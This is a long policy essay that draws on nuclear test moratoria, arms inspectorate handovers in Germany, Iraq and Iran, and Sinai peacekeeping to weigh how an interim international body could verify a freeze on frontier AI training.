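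The Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side thought it could detect cheating on its own. It still allowed underground tests, because banning them would have required inspectors, and it contained no verification provisions. In return for supporting the treaty, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff required a vigorous underground test programme and the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly, so that the country would not again lack equipment such as cable when it needed to test.

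The treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Richards and Zavales think the decision rested partly on bad estimates. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what American negotiators had wanted in 1963, largely because they had learned that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar strength. The network proposed in 1958 would have been about ten times as sensitive as the Americans said they needed.

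Better seismology might not have produced a full ban. Burr and Montford describe constant pressure from the Pentagon to resume testing, and the Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that American superiority required tests "in all environments". Officials who wanted to test for that reason would still have wanted to if detection had been perfect. But incorrect seismic estimates gave them a respectable technical argument when it did the most damage.

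### Gorbachev's halt and its private monitors

The next attempt was one-sided throughout. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing on 6 August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and offered to continue for as long as the United States also refrained. He renewed the halt several times, and it lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, examines why the Reagan administration rejected Gorbachev's offer. Its officials remembered that the Soviets had resumed testing in 1961 and, in the words of one of them, were determined "never to be taken in again". The Americans were also in the middle of developing new weapons, while the Soviet modernisation programme had slowed. Some American officials believed that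 Moscow had carried out extra tests just before stopping, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". Gorbachev also made the offer public a day after sending it privately, which Washington took as a sign that he wanted praise more than an agreement.

Instead of joining the Soviet testing halt, Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American test. The Soviet news agency called the invitation a distraction. Time reported that Gorbachev offered in December 1985 to let American inspectors in, but only if the United States joined the halt.

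On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. By late summer American scientists were operating seismometers at three places around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put more sensitive instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they would detect explosions on the site as small as a few tons.

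The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. A Pentagon-sponsored study in 1960 had estimated that installing 21 posts across the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion, though officials soon rejected the estimate as inflated. Watching one known site is a much smaller job than watching a whole country, but the private project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments beside a highly sensitive installation.

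NRDC saw itself as an honest broker and said it would like to turn the project over to the American government. The government would have received working equipment and an existing access agreement, the kind of handover an interim AI body would need. But the administration had other priorities and would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations in Nevada unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the measuring device it preferred.

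The stations also covered a limited area. On 1 August 1986 a tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, where earthquakes are rare. Smith reported in *Geosciences* that data from the surrounding region could not settle what it was, and that only readings from distant stations later identified it as an earthquake. Monitors at the declared site in Kazakhstan could not have vouched for a different site in the Arctic. Interim monitors of an AI freeze would have the same problem if they could enter only the data centres that a developer chose to show them.

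The American monitors' access also depended on the Soviet moratorium they were there to observe. After an American test in early February 1987, Gorbachev declared himself no longer bound by it. Before the first Soviet test, officials ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The head of NRDC's delegation had asked Gorbachev to let the instruments run, but he had refused. The order at least made it clear that a test was coming, but a government that wanted to cheat in secret would presumably find a less obvious excuse to shut off the instruments.

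No joint halt followed, but the two governments exchanged visits to their test sites in January 1988, measured each other's explosions later that year, and in 1990 ratified two treaties from the 1970s that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American project"), credit the private project with getting the official talks moving. Both claims are plausible, but relations between the superpowers were improving anyway, so it is hard to say how much either effort contributed.

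### The 1990s and the Commission in Vienna

Gorbachev stopped testing again in October 1991, and France paused in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt on a reluctant administration, and President Clinton later extended it. Britain also had to stop because it tested in Nevada. No international body checked these moratoria, but national seismic networks were by then far better than in 1958.

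The halt was never complete. China kept testing until July 1996, and France interrupted its own moratorium in 1995 for a final series of tests. The Soviet Union had used French tests as an excuse to resume its own in 1961, but this time neither Russia nor the United States resumed testing. Both had large stockpiles and decades of test data, the Cold War was over, and a treaty was close. Negotiations had begun in Geneva in January 1994, and in September 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground.

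After 30 years, the treaty is still not in force. All 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, to build the verification system before the treaty took effect, and the Commission already runs that system.

The full network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By November 2025, 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes data and analysis on to member states. The stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests,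 the last in 2017. Member states pay roughly $130 million a year for all this.

The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization is the closest precedent for an interim body that monitors a freeze without a treaty in force. It has detected nuclear tests very well. Detection did not stop North Korea from testing five more times after its first test, but responding was the job of governments and the UN Security Council, not the Commission.

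The Commission can only rehearse inspections, as it planned to do in Namibia in 2026, until the treaty is in force. After that, a member may request an inspection on a suspected violator's territory, which can go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. The current lack of inspections matters little when a signal is clear, but it means nobody can visit the site to investigate a faint one.

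Such a dispute arose in February 2026, when the American government accused China of carrying out a small test in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. The CTBTO said its network had detected nothing consistent with a weapon test explosion, and later described two tremors from the day of the alleged test that were too weak to identify. An inspection might have settled the matter, but in almost 30 years neither country had ratified the treaty that would permit one.

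The political support for the halt has weakened too. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Governments can use the network to detect a rival's test of a sizeable bomb, but this gives them no reason to hold back if they have decided they want to test.

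### What the lasting halts had in common

The 1958–61 moratorium collapsed even though the powers negotiated for most of it and had an agreed technical design. The timing of a halt seems to have mattered more than negotiations. Bidgood and Revill suggest that others are more likely to reciprocate a step when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation and when the side taking it gives up a lot and cannot easily reverse it. The Americans thought the Soviet offers of 1958 and 1985 did not meet these conditions, because a country that has just finished a series of tests gives up little by pausing. By the mid-1990s neither superpower had an urgent use for more tests.

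An AI developer that announced a freeze the week after finishing its best model would invite the same suspicion. The freeze would be more convincing if the developer stopped halfway through a large training run and let outsiders confirm this, but that is also when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

The agreements that did follow also matched what the parties could check. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but by 1996 the parties could agree to a full ban because seismologists had learned to recognise underground explosions from 30 years of data. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of better detection from that of the end of the Cold War, which probably explains more of the success in the 1990s than any feature of the moratoria. They are still a reason to begin work on detection early, since the best method for telling explosions from earthquakes arrived just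 too late for the 1963 treaty.

### A training run does not shake the ground

Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in other countries recorded North Korea's nuclear tests within minutes, even though it never signed the test-ban treaty or invited anyone in to monitor its tests. A training run sends out no such signal. Outsiders can measure a large data centre's power use and heat, but the same chips train and run models, so monitors would need access to the building, the chips or the records to know which was happening. An AI body would therefore have to start with the kind of intrusive inspection that the CTBTO, after three decades, still has no authority to carry out.

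Detecting a tremor was always easier than deciding whether an earthquake or a nuclear test had caused it. Seismologists eventually found a physical difference between the two that a tester could not easily hide. There may be no such difference between AI training and ordinary use, because the owner of the chips chooses the software.

Research is also harder to separate from the banned activity in AI than it was in nuclear testing. Eisenhower could keep his laboratories working through the moratorium and say so openly, because designers still wanted an explosion to prove a new warhead. AI research on a few chips can itself reduce the size of the training run that a developer would later have to hide.

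One advantage of monitoring AI training rather than nuclear tests is that inspectors who already had access could find a frontier training run in time to stop it. Such a run usually takes weeks or months, whereas a seismometer registers a nuclear test only after the bomb has gone off.

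## What happened when one inspectorate replaced another

Inspectors can catch a training run in progress only if they still have access, and a handover puts that access at risk. The nuclear test moratoria offer little evidence about handovers, because the only foreign monitors at a test site belonged to a private project that no government took over. Countries whose weapons other states had limited offer better evidence. One inspectorate replaced another in Germany in 1927, West Germany in 1955 and Iraq between 1998 and 2002. In Iran after 2013, the inspectors stayed but the agreement they worked under changed.

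Inspectors rely on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of counts, seals and camera footage that lets them infer that what they counted last month is still there. A gap in monitoring breaks that record. In these cases, the gap did not always fall between one body's departure and the next one's arrival.

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and forbade it tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for land, sea and air weapons, supervised the disarmament. The treaty let them go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wanted (Office of the Historian, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*). Germany had to supply any documents they needed and pay their costs, which came to 21.8 million gold marks for the military commission alone.

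These broad rights did not make Germany comply. The military commission's last big effort was a general inspection that began in September 1924 and involved almost 800 visits in six weeks. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, reports that the inspectors found Germany had not corrected most of the violations the Allies had listed two years earlier. Germany had also re-created its banned general staff under another name. The commission remained for two more years before the handover, but its work became mostly clerical.

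By then the Allies disagreed about what inspection was for. Britain wanted to settle the remaining violations and leave, while France wanted proof that Germany was unable and unwilling to attack it. Relations with Germany improved after the Locarno agreements of 1925, and Germany joined the League of Nations the following year. In December 1926 the governments agreed to withdraw the military commission on 31 January 1927, though they were still arguing about fortifications in eastern Germany.

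The League inherited a right to investigate under Article 213 of the treaty, which obliged Germany to assist any investigation that the League's Council ordered, by majority vote if necessary. The Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles* describes a fairly serious plan for using this right, under which teams of at least three experts of different nationalities would have extensive powers of entry and search. In June 1925 the Council asked Germany to confirm that it would cooperate, but Germany did not. France pressed for permanent inspectors in the Rhineland, the German territory along the French border, but eventually gave up.

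The League's right to investigate took effect on the day the commission left, so on paper there was no monitoring gap, but the League had no inspectors in Germany. According to Hansard, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that the Council had received the commission's final report. A government had to complain before the Council could act, and Germany now sat on the Council. The Council never ordered an investigation in Germany. The only case it handled under these rules concerned five wagonloads of machine-gun parts that Austrian customs officers seized on the Hungarian border in 1928, and it could not determine where they were going.

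The handover also left no working way to pursue complaints. A committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch kept reporting German violations to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that had overseen the old commission. The British ambassador refused to sign any protest because his government considered this the League's responsibility now. Nobody took the complaints to the League, and the Conference dissolved in 1931. The division of work had been confusing from the start. According to Hansard (1927), the British government said the League supervised only the clauses Germany had already fully carried out, while other requirements were still unmet.

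Small-scale inspection remained possible. The Allies wanted Germany to demolish 88 fortification works, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. Germany rejected inspection teams but accepted visits by individual experts, who confirmed by mid-1927 that it had demolished all 28.

Burns and Urquidi conclude that violations did not increase after the commission left, but only tentatively, because they had incomplete German documents. Some of the worst violations had begun while the commission was still there. HistoryNet describes secret negotiations in the early 1920s to develop weapons in the Soviet Union, beyond the inspectors' reach. After 1927, military attachés and intelligence services found many violations without a formal right of access. In January 1930 the British army's chief of staff listed eight kinds of violation, including illegal training and research on forbidden weapons,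 but did not think the German army threatened peace. In 1931 the German army had only 70 aircraft, and as late as March 1933 it had ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland.

Large-scale rearmament began under Hitler, at first in secret. The arms maker Krupp disguised its mass production of tanks as tractor manufacture, according to German History in Documents and Images. In March 1935 the government revealed its air force and introduced conscription. The League Council condemned this and did nothing more. Three months later Britain signed an agreement allowing Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of its own. Germany's own announcements had given these governments evidence as clear as any inspector could have provided. A resident inspectorate might have helped in 1933 or 1934, when Hitler would have had to deceive or expel it, and an expulsion would have been an early warning.

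### West Germany in 1955

After the Second World War the United States, Britain and France set up a Military Security Board to keep West Germany disarmed. The Board supervised military organisations, industry and scientific research, and it could inspect widely because the three powers occupied the country. It ended with the occupation on 5 May 1955.

Its replacement was part of a bargain in which West Germany would rearm within the Western alliance, promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and accept limits on some other arms. The Paris Agreements of October 1954 created the Western European Union (WEU), in which West Germany joined Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and gave it an Agency for the Control of Armaments. *Western European Union* (1955), a note in the journal International Organization, recorded that the WEU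 came into being on 6 May 1955 and that its Council appointed an Italian admiral to run the Agency. The formal gap between the two inspectorates therefore lasted about a day, although the Agency still had to recruit its inspectors.

The new access rights were much weaker than an occupier's. The Agency had about 20 experts, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. These experts compared members' declarations with other records and made visits, but they needed a company's consent to inspect a private factory, because France never ratified the convention that would have allowed stronger access rights. The Agency never checked France's nuclear weapons. In 1970, CVCE notes, France failed to declare Mirage aircraft that it had built for Israel and then withheld under an embargo.

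Even so, West Germany did not rearm in secret, and CVCE credits the Agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. Although the Agency was created mainly out of fear of Germany, most of its disputes came from rivalry between France and Britain.

One reason is that West Germany gained sovereignty, an army and membership of the alliance, according to HISTORY.com's *Allies end occupation of West Germany* (2009). It also belonged to the body that inspected it, and the Agency covered the other members' forces on the European mainland too. West Germany could ask for limits to be changed, and in 1958 the WEU Council approved its requests to make guided anti-tank missiles and to build a training ship of up to 5,000 tons, according to Hansard (1959). A generation earlier, the Weimar government had wanted modern anti-tank guns and had issued its troops with guns that were complete except that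 the barrels and shanks were wooden.

Foreign armies were probably more important than the Agency. In March 1955 President Eisenhower promised to keep American units in Europe, including Germany (WITA, *Statement by the President of United States Policy*, 1955). Troop commitments on the continent also reassured France about German rearmament (CVCE, 2012), and West Germany needed its allies because it faced the Soviet army. The Agency's twenty experts in Paris could not have restrained a government that wanted to break out, but they did not have to while allied troops were stationed in West Germany.

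### Iraq between 1998 and 2002

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to destroy them and then monitor civilian industries that could make more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq agreed to inspections "anytime anywhere", a phrase quoted by New Lines Magazine, but repeatedly obstructed them. Many expected the work to take about a year, but it took more than seven, partly because Iraq hid its biological programme until the mid-1990s.

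In 1991 Iraq also destroyed many weapons on its own, along with the records. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, concludes that this made a full accounting impossible. An AI developer that deleted a forbidden model before inspectors arrived would create the same problem, because nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy.

UNSCOM's second weakness was that it depended on governments to lend it staff and equipment. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 the United States admitted that inspectors had installed equipment used to spy on Saddam Hussein, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*.

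Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's inspectors in October 1998, and they left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* recounts that the two governments justified the bombing with an UNSCOM report that the Security Council had not yet had a chance to discuss. Russia, France and China concluded that the old arrangement was no longer viable.

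The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) a year later, with those three countries abstaining. According to the Washington Institute, the resolution offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated, but Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors for almost three years. At first, UNMOVIC could not enter sites that Iraq had declared "presidential", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to strengthen UNMOVIC's rights. Inspections resumed on 27 November, after a gap of just over 47 months, as American forces gathered in the Gulf.

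UNMOVIC used the wait to correct UNSCOM's mistakes. It employed its own inspectors, from a wider range of countries, and trained them for several weeks before sending them out. It bought most of its own equipment and separated field operations from analysis. But it kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, and once inspections started, its field teams and report writers competed for the few people who knew Iraq well.

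The gap in inspections let Iraq resume some forbidden work. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq hid several banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, halted them once monitoring was fully working, and did more banned missile work between 1999 and 2002. This sequence is good evidence that inspectors deterred some banned work, even though UNMOVIC, as an inspectorate, had an interest in saying so.

Iraq did not, however, use the gap to rebuild the arsenal that most people feared. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American and British investigation that questioned Saddam and his senior officials, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, although Saddam hoped to recover these capabilities after sanctions ended. Since Iraq held back even without inspectors,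 sanctions and the hope of ending them must have restrained it too.

While there were no inspectors in Iraq, Western intelligence agencies relied on assumptions. American analysts judged in October 2002 that Iraq had kept up its chemical weapons work and expanded its biological programme since inspections ended. UNMOVIC had less than four months to test such claims, and a state under suspicion could hardly prove that it had no banned weapons. UNMOVIC later called proving a negative a recipe for "unending inspections". The inspectors left in March 2003, and the war began that month.

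### Iran since 2013

The agreement with Iran began as an interim freeze, which Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) reached on 24 November 2013. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, dispose of its more highly enriched stock and install no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in return for limited relief from sanctions. The IAEA, which was already inspecting Iran's declared nuclear sites, gained daily access to the two main enrichment plants and could visit centrifuge workshops.

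Negotiators had planned for six months, but the freeze lasted from January 2014 until permanent limits replaced it in January 2016. The full agreement, reached in July 2015, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and lifted many more sanctions. The same inspectors worked throughout, so the change to permanent terms caused no gap in inspections. Of these cases, this is the best example of a temporary arrangement lasting until a permanent one replaced it.

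President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had found that Iran was within its limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it ended the extra access it had granted under the agreement. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage, and in 2022 it removed cameras as well. Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants, but the agency could no longer work out how many centrifuges Iran had made.

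Inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites collapsed in June 2025. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. This chronology comes from the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September it agreed new inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo, but later that month Britain, France and Germany completed the process that restored UN sanctions. Inspectors visited the Tehran research reactor and other undamaged sites in the autumn, according to Vestnik Kavkaza. On 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

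A second war began in February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that by mid-November inspectors had been out of the bombed sites for more than 16 months. The only site they had visited recently was the Bushehr power station, in September. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister refused access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the agency wanted to see the damage to judge how well American weapons had worked, and Iraq had much the same suspicion of UNSCOM.

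The IAEA does not know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this figure describes the stock on 13 June 2025, not today, and that the agency's inability to verify the stock does not prove that Iran diverted it. Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) reports that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge of the material. According to Fakti.bg's *IAEA*, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that it had seen no sign of rebuilding at the damaged sites. Rebuilding is visible from outside, but a few hundred kilograms of uranium are much harder to trace, and the weights of an AI model, which fit on a few disks, would be harder still.

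Missing a single visit can leave inspectors without basic facts about a site. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks began before they could visit. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

### Why some arrangements held

| Handover | Access rights | Monitoring gap | What the inspected state gained | Powers behind the inspectors | Outcome |
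|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1927 | Any site, then only by order of the League Council | None on paper, permanent in practice | A League seat and an early end to occupation | Britain and France disagreed | Limited violations, then open rearmament |
| West Germany, 1955 | An occupier's powers, then declarations and agreed visits | About a day on paper | Sovereignty, an army and allies | United on the main bargain | Limits held, and members relaxed some by agreement |
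| Iraq, 1998–2002 | Broad, then weaker, then very broad | Just over 47 months | Only an offer to suspend sanctions | Divided, then briefly united | Banned missile work, then invasion |
| Iran, 2013–16 | Daily at the main plants, then permanent monitoring | None at the handover, but partial from 2021 and severe from June 2025 | Relief from sanctions, until 2018 | United until 2018 | Limits held until 2019, then access collapsed |

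Continuity of access and records does not explain why some limits held. In the German handover of 1927, the new right of inspection took effect at once and the old commission's report was available, but Germany was not restrained. West Germany kept its promises under an agency with far less access than its predecessor. Iran's smooth handover in 2016 did not prevent the agreement from failing two years later.

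Continuity of inspection mattered more for whether others could believe a state that was complying. Iraq was largely telling the truth in December 2002 when it said it had no banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could not prove it. If Iran has diverted no nuclear material since June 2025, it is now in much the same position. A long gap in inspections can therefore cause an agreement to collapse even when both sides are complying.

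The outcomes fit better with what each country stood to gain from the new order. West Germany had the most to lose by cheating. Iran complied while it was getting sanctions relief and for about a year afterwards, presumably hoping Europe would make up for the American withdrawal. Iraq had only a promise from a divided Security Council, and it let inspectors back in because it faced invasion.

Weimar Germany is harder to explain, because it gained a good deal from cooperation and still cheated. It cheated on a small scale, and Burns and Urquidi cite research by the historian Berenice Carroll suggesting that fear of damaging its foreign policy was one restraint. That fear weakened once Germany had secured the benefits. The last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and the Allies then had little to withhold. West Germany's main benefit, by contrast, was protection,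 which its allies had to keep providing. In an AI truce, a continuing supply of chips or continuing access to the other side's safety research would give a party more reason to comply than a single payment at the start.

These cases also fit the view that inspections depend on unity among the powers behind them. UNMOVIC lists the cohesion of the Security Council's permanent members as a precondition for effective inspection. The Council failed for three years to get inspectors into Iraq while it was divided, but they arrived within three weeks of its vote once it was united. Iran's agreement worked while six powers supported it. By October 2026, Russia and China were opposing even a Security Council meeting on the subject.

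But unity may be partly a result of success. Powers find it easier to agree about a state that is behaving well, and the credible threat of war that accompanied the 2002 vote on Iraq may have done more than the vote itself. The agreement was also limited, and within four months the powers that had reached it were arguing over whether the same resolution permitted an invasion.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The clearest success had nearly everything in its favour, including foreign armies and a shared enemy, so it does not show which of these advantages an interim AI body could do without. Each failure had several causes. In every case, strong states had imposed limits on a weaker one or bargained for them under pressure, whereas an AI truce would be a self-imposed freeze that required the United States and China to inspect each other. The nearest parallel is France,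 a major power that the WEU's Agency was also supposed to inspect. France kept the Agency away from its most important weapons.

An AI freeze leaves less time for a gap between inspectorates. If a follower needs about a year to catch a frozen leader, a gap a quarter as long as Iraq's would use up the time available to respond. The old and new inspectors could avoid a gap by working together for a few months, counting chips and agreeing the baseline before the first team left. Nobody tried this in 1927, 1955 or 1998. The new body would need its right of entry before the handover, and would benefit from using it at least once while the old inspectors were still there, because the League's right seemed adequate but proved inadequate when it was needed.

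## Peacekeeping and policing forces as guarantors of a truce

Inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop one. The inspectors in West Germany had allied armies nearby, but those armies were there for other reasons. Some truces have had their own international force, here called a policing force, to separate the parties, watch them or compel them to comply.

A force that only monitors a truce needs the parties' consent but can be small and lightly armed, while a force that enforces one must be able to defeat whichever party breaks it, with or without that party's consent. Governments have set up many monitoring forces, but they have discussed and never built an international force that could compel a great power.

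### Four monitors in the Sinai

Between 1956 and 1982, four monitoring bodies worked in the Sinai, the Egyptian desert that borders Israel. The two countries and the terrain stayed the same, so the Sinai is a good place to see what changes when one body replaces another.

Israel invaded the Sinai in October 1956, and Britain and France joined the attack to seize the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created the UN Emergency Force (UNEF). Its soldiers, about 6,000 at the peak, supervised the invaders' withdrawal and then patrolled the frontier. They also held a post at Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the strait that Israeli ships use to reach the Red Sea.

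The Assembly can recommend a force but cannot make a country accept it. Israel refused to have UNEF on its side of the border, so the force depended on Egypt's consent. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, believed that Egypt had committed to let the force stay until its task was complete. He recorded this in a private memorandum, but Egypt had never signed anything so definite.

The frontier stayed mostly quiet for ten years. On 16 May 1967, with Egyptian troops moving into the Sinai, an Egyptian general told UNEF's commander to pull his men back from the border. Two days later Egypt formally asked the whole force to leave, and Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, agreed the same day. He saw no legal basis for the force to stay, and India and Yugoslavia, which supplied many of the soldiers, were ready to bring theirs home. He asked Israel to let the force move to its side of the frontier,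 but Israel refused. Egypt then closed the strait to Israeli ships, and on 5 June Israel attacked.

Critics were too harsh in blaming U Thant for the war, since a few thousand lightly armed men could not have held off the Egyptian army. But Egypt could not easily have closed the strait while UN soldiers held Sharm el-Sheikh, and Israel had long said it would treat a closure as an act of war. The expulsion also gave everyone 18 days' warning.

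After the next war, in October 1973, the Security Council set up a second UNEF. Up to 7,000 soldiers held a buffer zone between the two armies, and the zone moved east as Israel withdrew in stages. Egypt could no longer legally dismiss the force alone, because the Council now decided when it left. But the Council initially authorised the force for only six months at a time, so any country with a veto could end it by blocking a renewal, even if Egypt and Israel both wanted it to stay.

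The third monitor, the Sinai Field Mission, began work alongside the second UNEF in February 1976. Israel had agreed the previous September to give up the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes for tanks through the western Sinai, on condition that Americans watched them. The mission had no more than 200 American civilians, most of them employees of a Texas contractor. They planted sensors that detected ground vibration, sound and heat from passing vehicles. When a sensor went off, staff at a watch station identified what had triggered it and reported any violation to both sides. Mission staff also checked the one listening post each country kept in the area.

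Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979 and expected UN soldiers to monitor it. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty and would not let the Security Council renew the force for that purpose, so the second UNEF's mandate lapsed that July. Israel rejected the UN's unarmed truce observers as a substitute. In September the three governments agreed to give the job to the Field Mission. Its staff, who had been guarding two passes, then counted Egyptian troops and equipment across a large part of the Sinai, on the ground and from the air, until April 1982. They could start at short notice because they were already there, both sides trusted them and the mission did not need the Security Council's approval.

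The treaty's permanent monitor also had to come from outside the UN. President Carter had promised to organise a force if the UN Security Council would not supply one, and in May 1981 the Council's president confirmed that its members could not agree. That August, Egypt and Israel signed a protocol creating the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), which began work on 25 April 1982, the day Israel finished leaving the Sinai.

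The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) checks that Egypt keeps no more than one division of up to 22,000 men in the western Sinai and only police in the strip nearest Israel. It also checks that Israel obeys limits on its forces in a narrow strip on its own side of the border. The observers must check at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either side asks. Egypt, Israel and the United States pay most of the MFO's costs.

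| Monitor | Legal basis | Who could end it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UNEF, 1956–67 | General Assembly resolution and Egypt's consent | Egypt | War within three weeks |
| Second UNEF, 1973–79 | Security Council mandate, renewed at intervals | Any permanent member of the Council | Peace treaty, then a lapse |
| Sinai Field Mission, 1976–82 | Agreement between Egypt, Israel and the United States | The United States, or both parties together | Handover to the MFO on schedule |
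| MFO, from 1982 | Protocol to the peace treaty | Egypt and Israel together | More than 40 years of peace |

The long peace owes more to changed politics than to the MFO's better legal design. Egypt got the whole Sinai back, Israel got recognition from its strongest neighbour, and both have received large amounts of American aid since. In 1967 neither had anything comparable to lose. The legal design mattered more in 1979, when a Soviet veto could have left the new treaty without a monitor just as Israel was starting to hand over territory.

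### Whether peace lasts longer with peacekeepers

The Sinai had an unusually generous patron, so its long peace may be a poor guide to peacekeeping in general. Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University whose work compares many conflicts at once, points out that studies of single missions either ignore what would have happened without peacekeepers or guess at it, so they are a weak guide too.

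Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, compared how long peace lasted with and without peacekeepers after civil conflicts between 1944 and 1997. After controlling as far as possible for the difficulty of each case, she found that peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by more than 55 per cent. If a truce had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, cutting that to 4.5 per cent would lower its chance of collapsing within five years from 41 per cent to about 21 per cent.

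Selection can bias any such comparison because the UN does not send peacekeepers to conflicts at random. Peacekeepers will look more effective than they are if the UN prefers easy cases, and less effective if it prefers hard ones. Fortna therefore studied where peacekeepers go before estimating their effect. Gilligan and Sergenti, in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), instead matched post-Cold War conflicts that received a UN mission with similar conflicts that did not. Missions that arrived after the fighting had stopped still made peace last longer, but missions sent into a continuing war had no measurable effect on when it ended.

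Matching can correct only for things that researchers can measure. Two enemies who agree to admit peacekeepers may already have decided to stop fighting, and no data set records that decision. The true effect of consent-based missions could therefore be smaller than the estimates, but it is unlikely to be zero, since studies using different methods and samples find effects in the same direction. In *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), Walter, Howard and Fortna review the quantitative research and conclude that the link between the two is strong enough for researchers to move on from asking whether peacekeeping works to asking how, when and why. They do not pool the studies into a single estimate, and they openly acknowledge the limits of the data.

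Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) covers 48 ceasefires between states after the Second World War, which are a closer model for a truce between governments than civil wars are. Peace lasted longer after ceasefires with demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from a third party and joint commissions to settle disputes. Fortna controlled for factors such as how decisively one side had won, the two sides' history of conflict and what was at stake. But 48 ceasefires is a small sample for separating the effects of features that often occur together, and very few of the wars were between great powers.

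In *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, an interview with Legatis (2011), Fortna described four ways peacekeepers help: they make war more costly and peace more rewarding, calm each side's fears about the other's intentions, stop accidents from escalating, and keep governments from abusing their opponents during the transition. None of this requires much firepower. Her book *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) found that missions relying on consent did about as well as missions authorised to use force. Missions that offer benefits for good behaviour also have a lower rate of relapse into war, whether or not they may use force.

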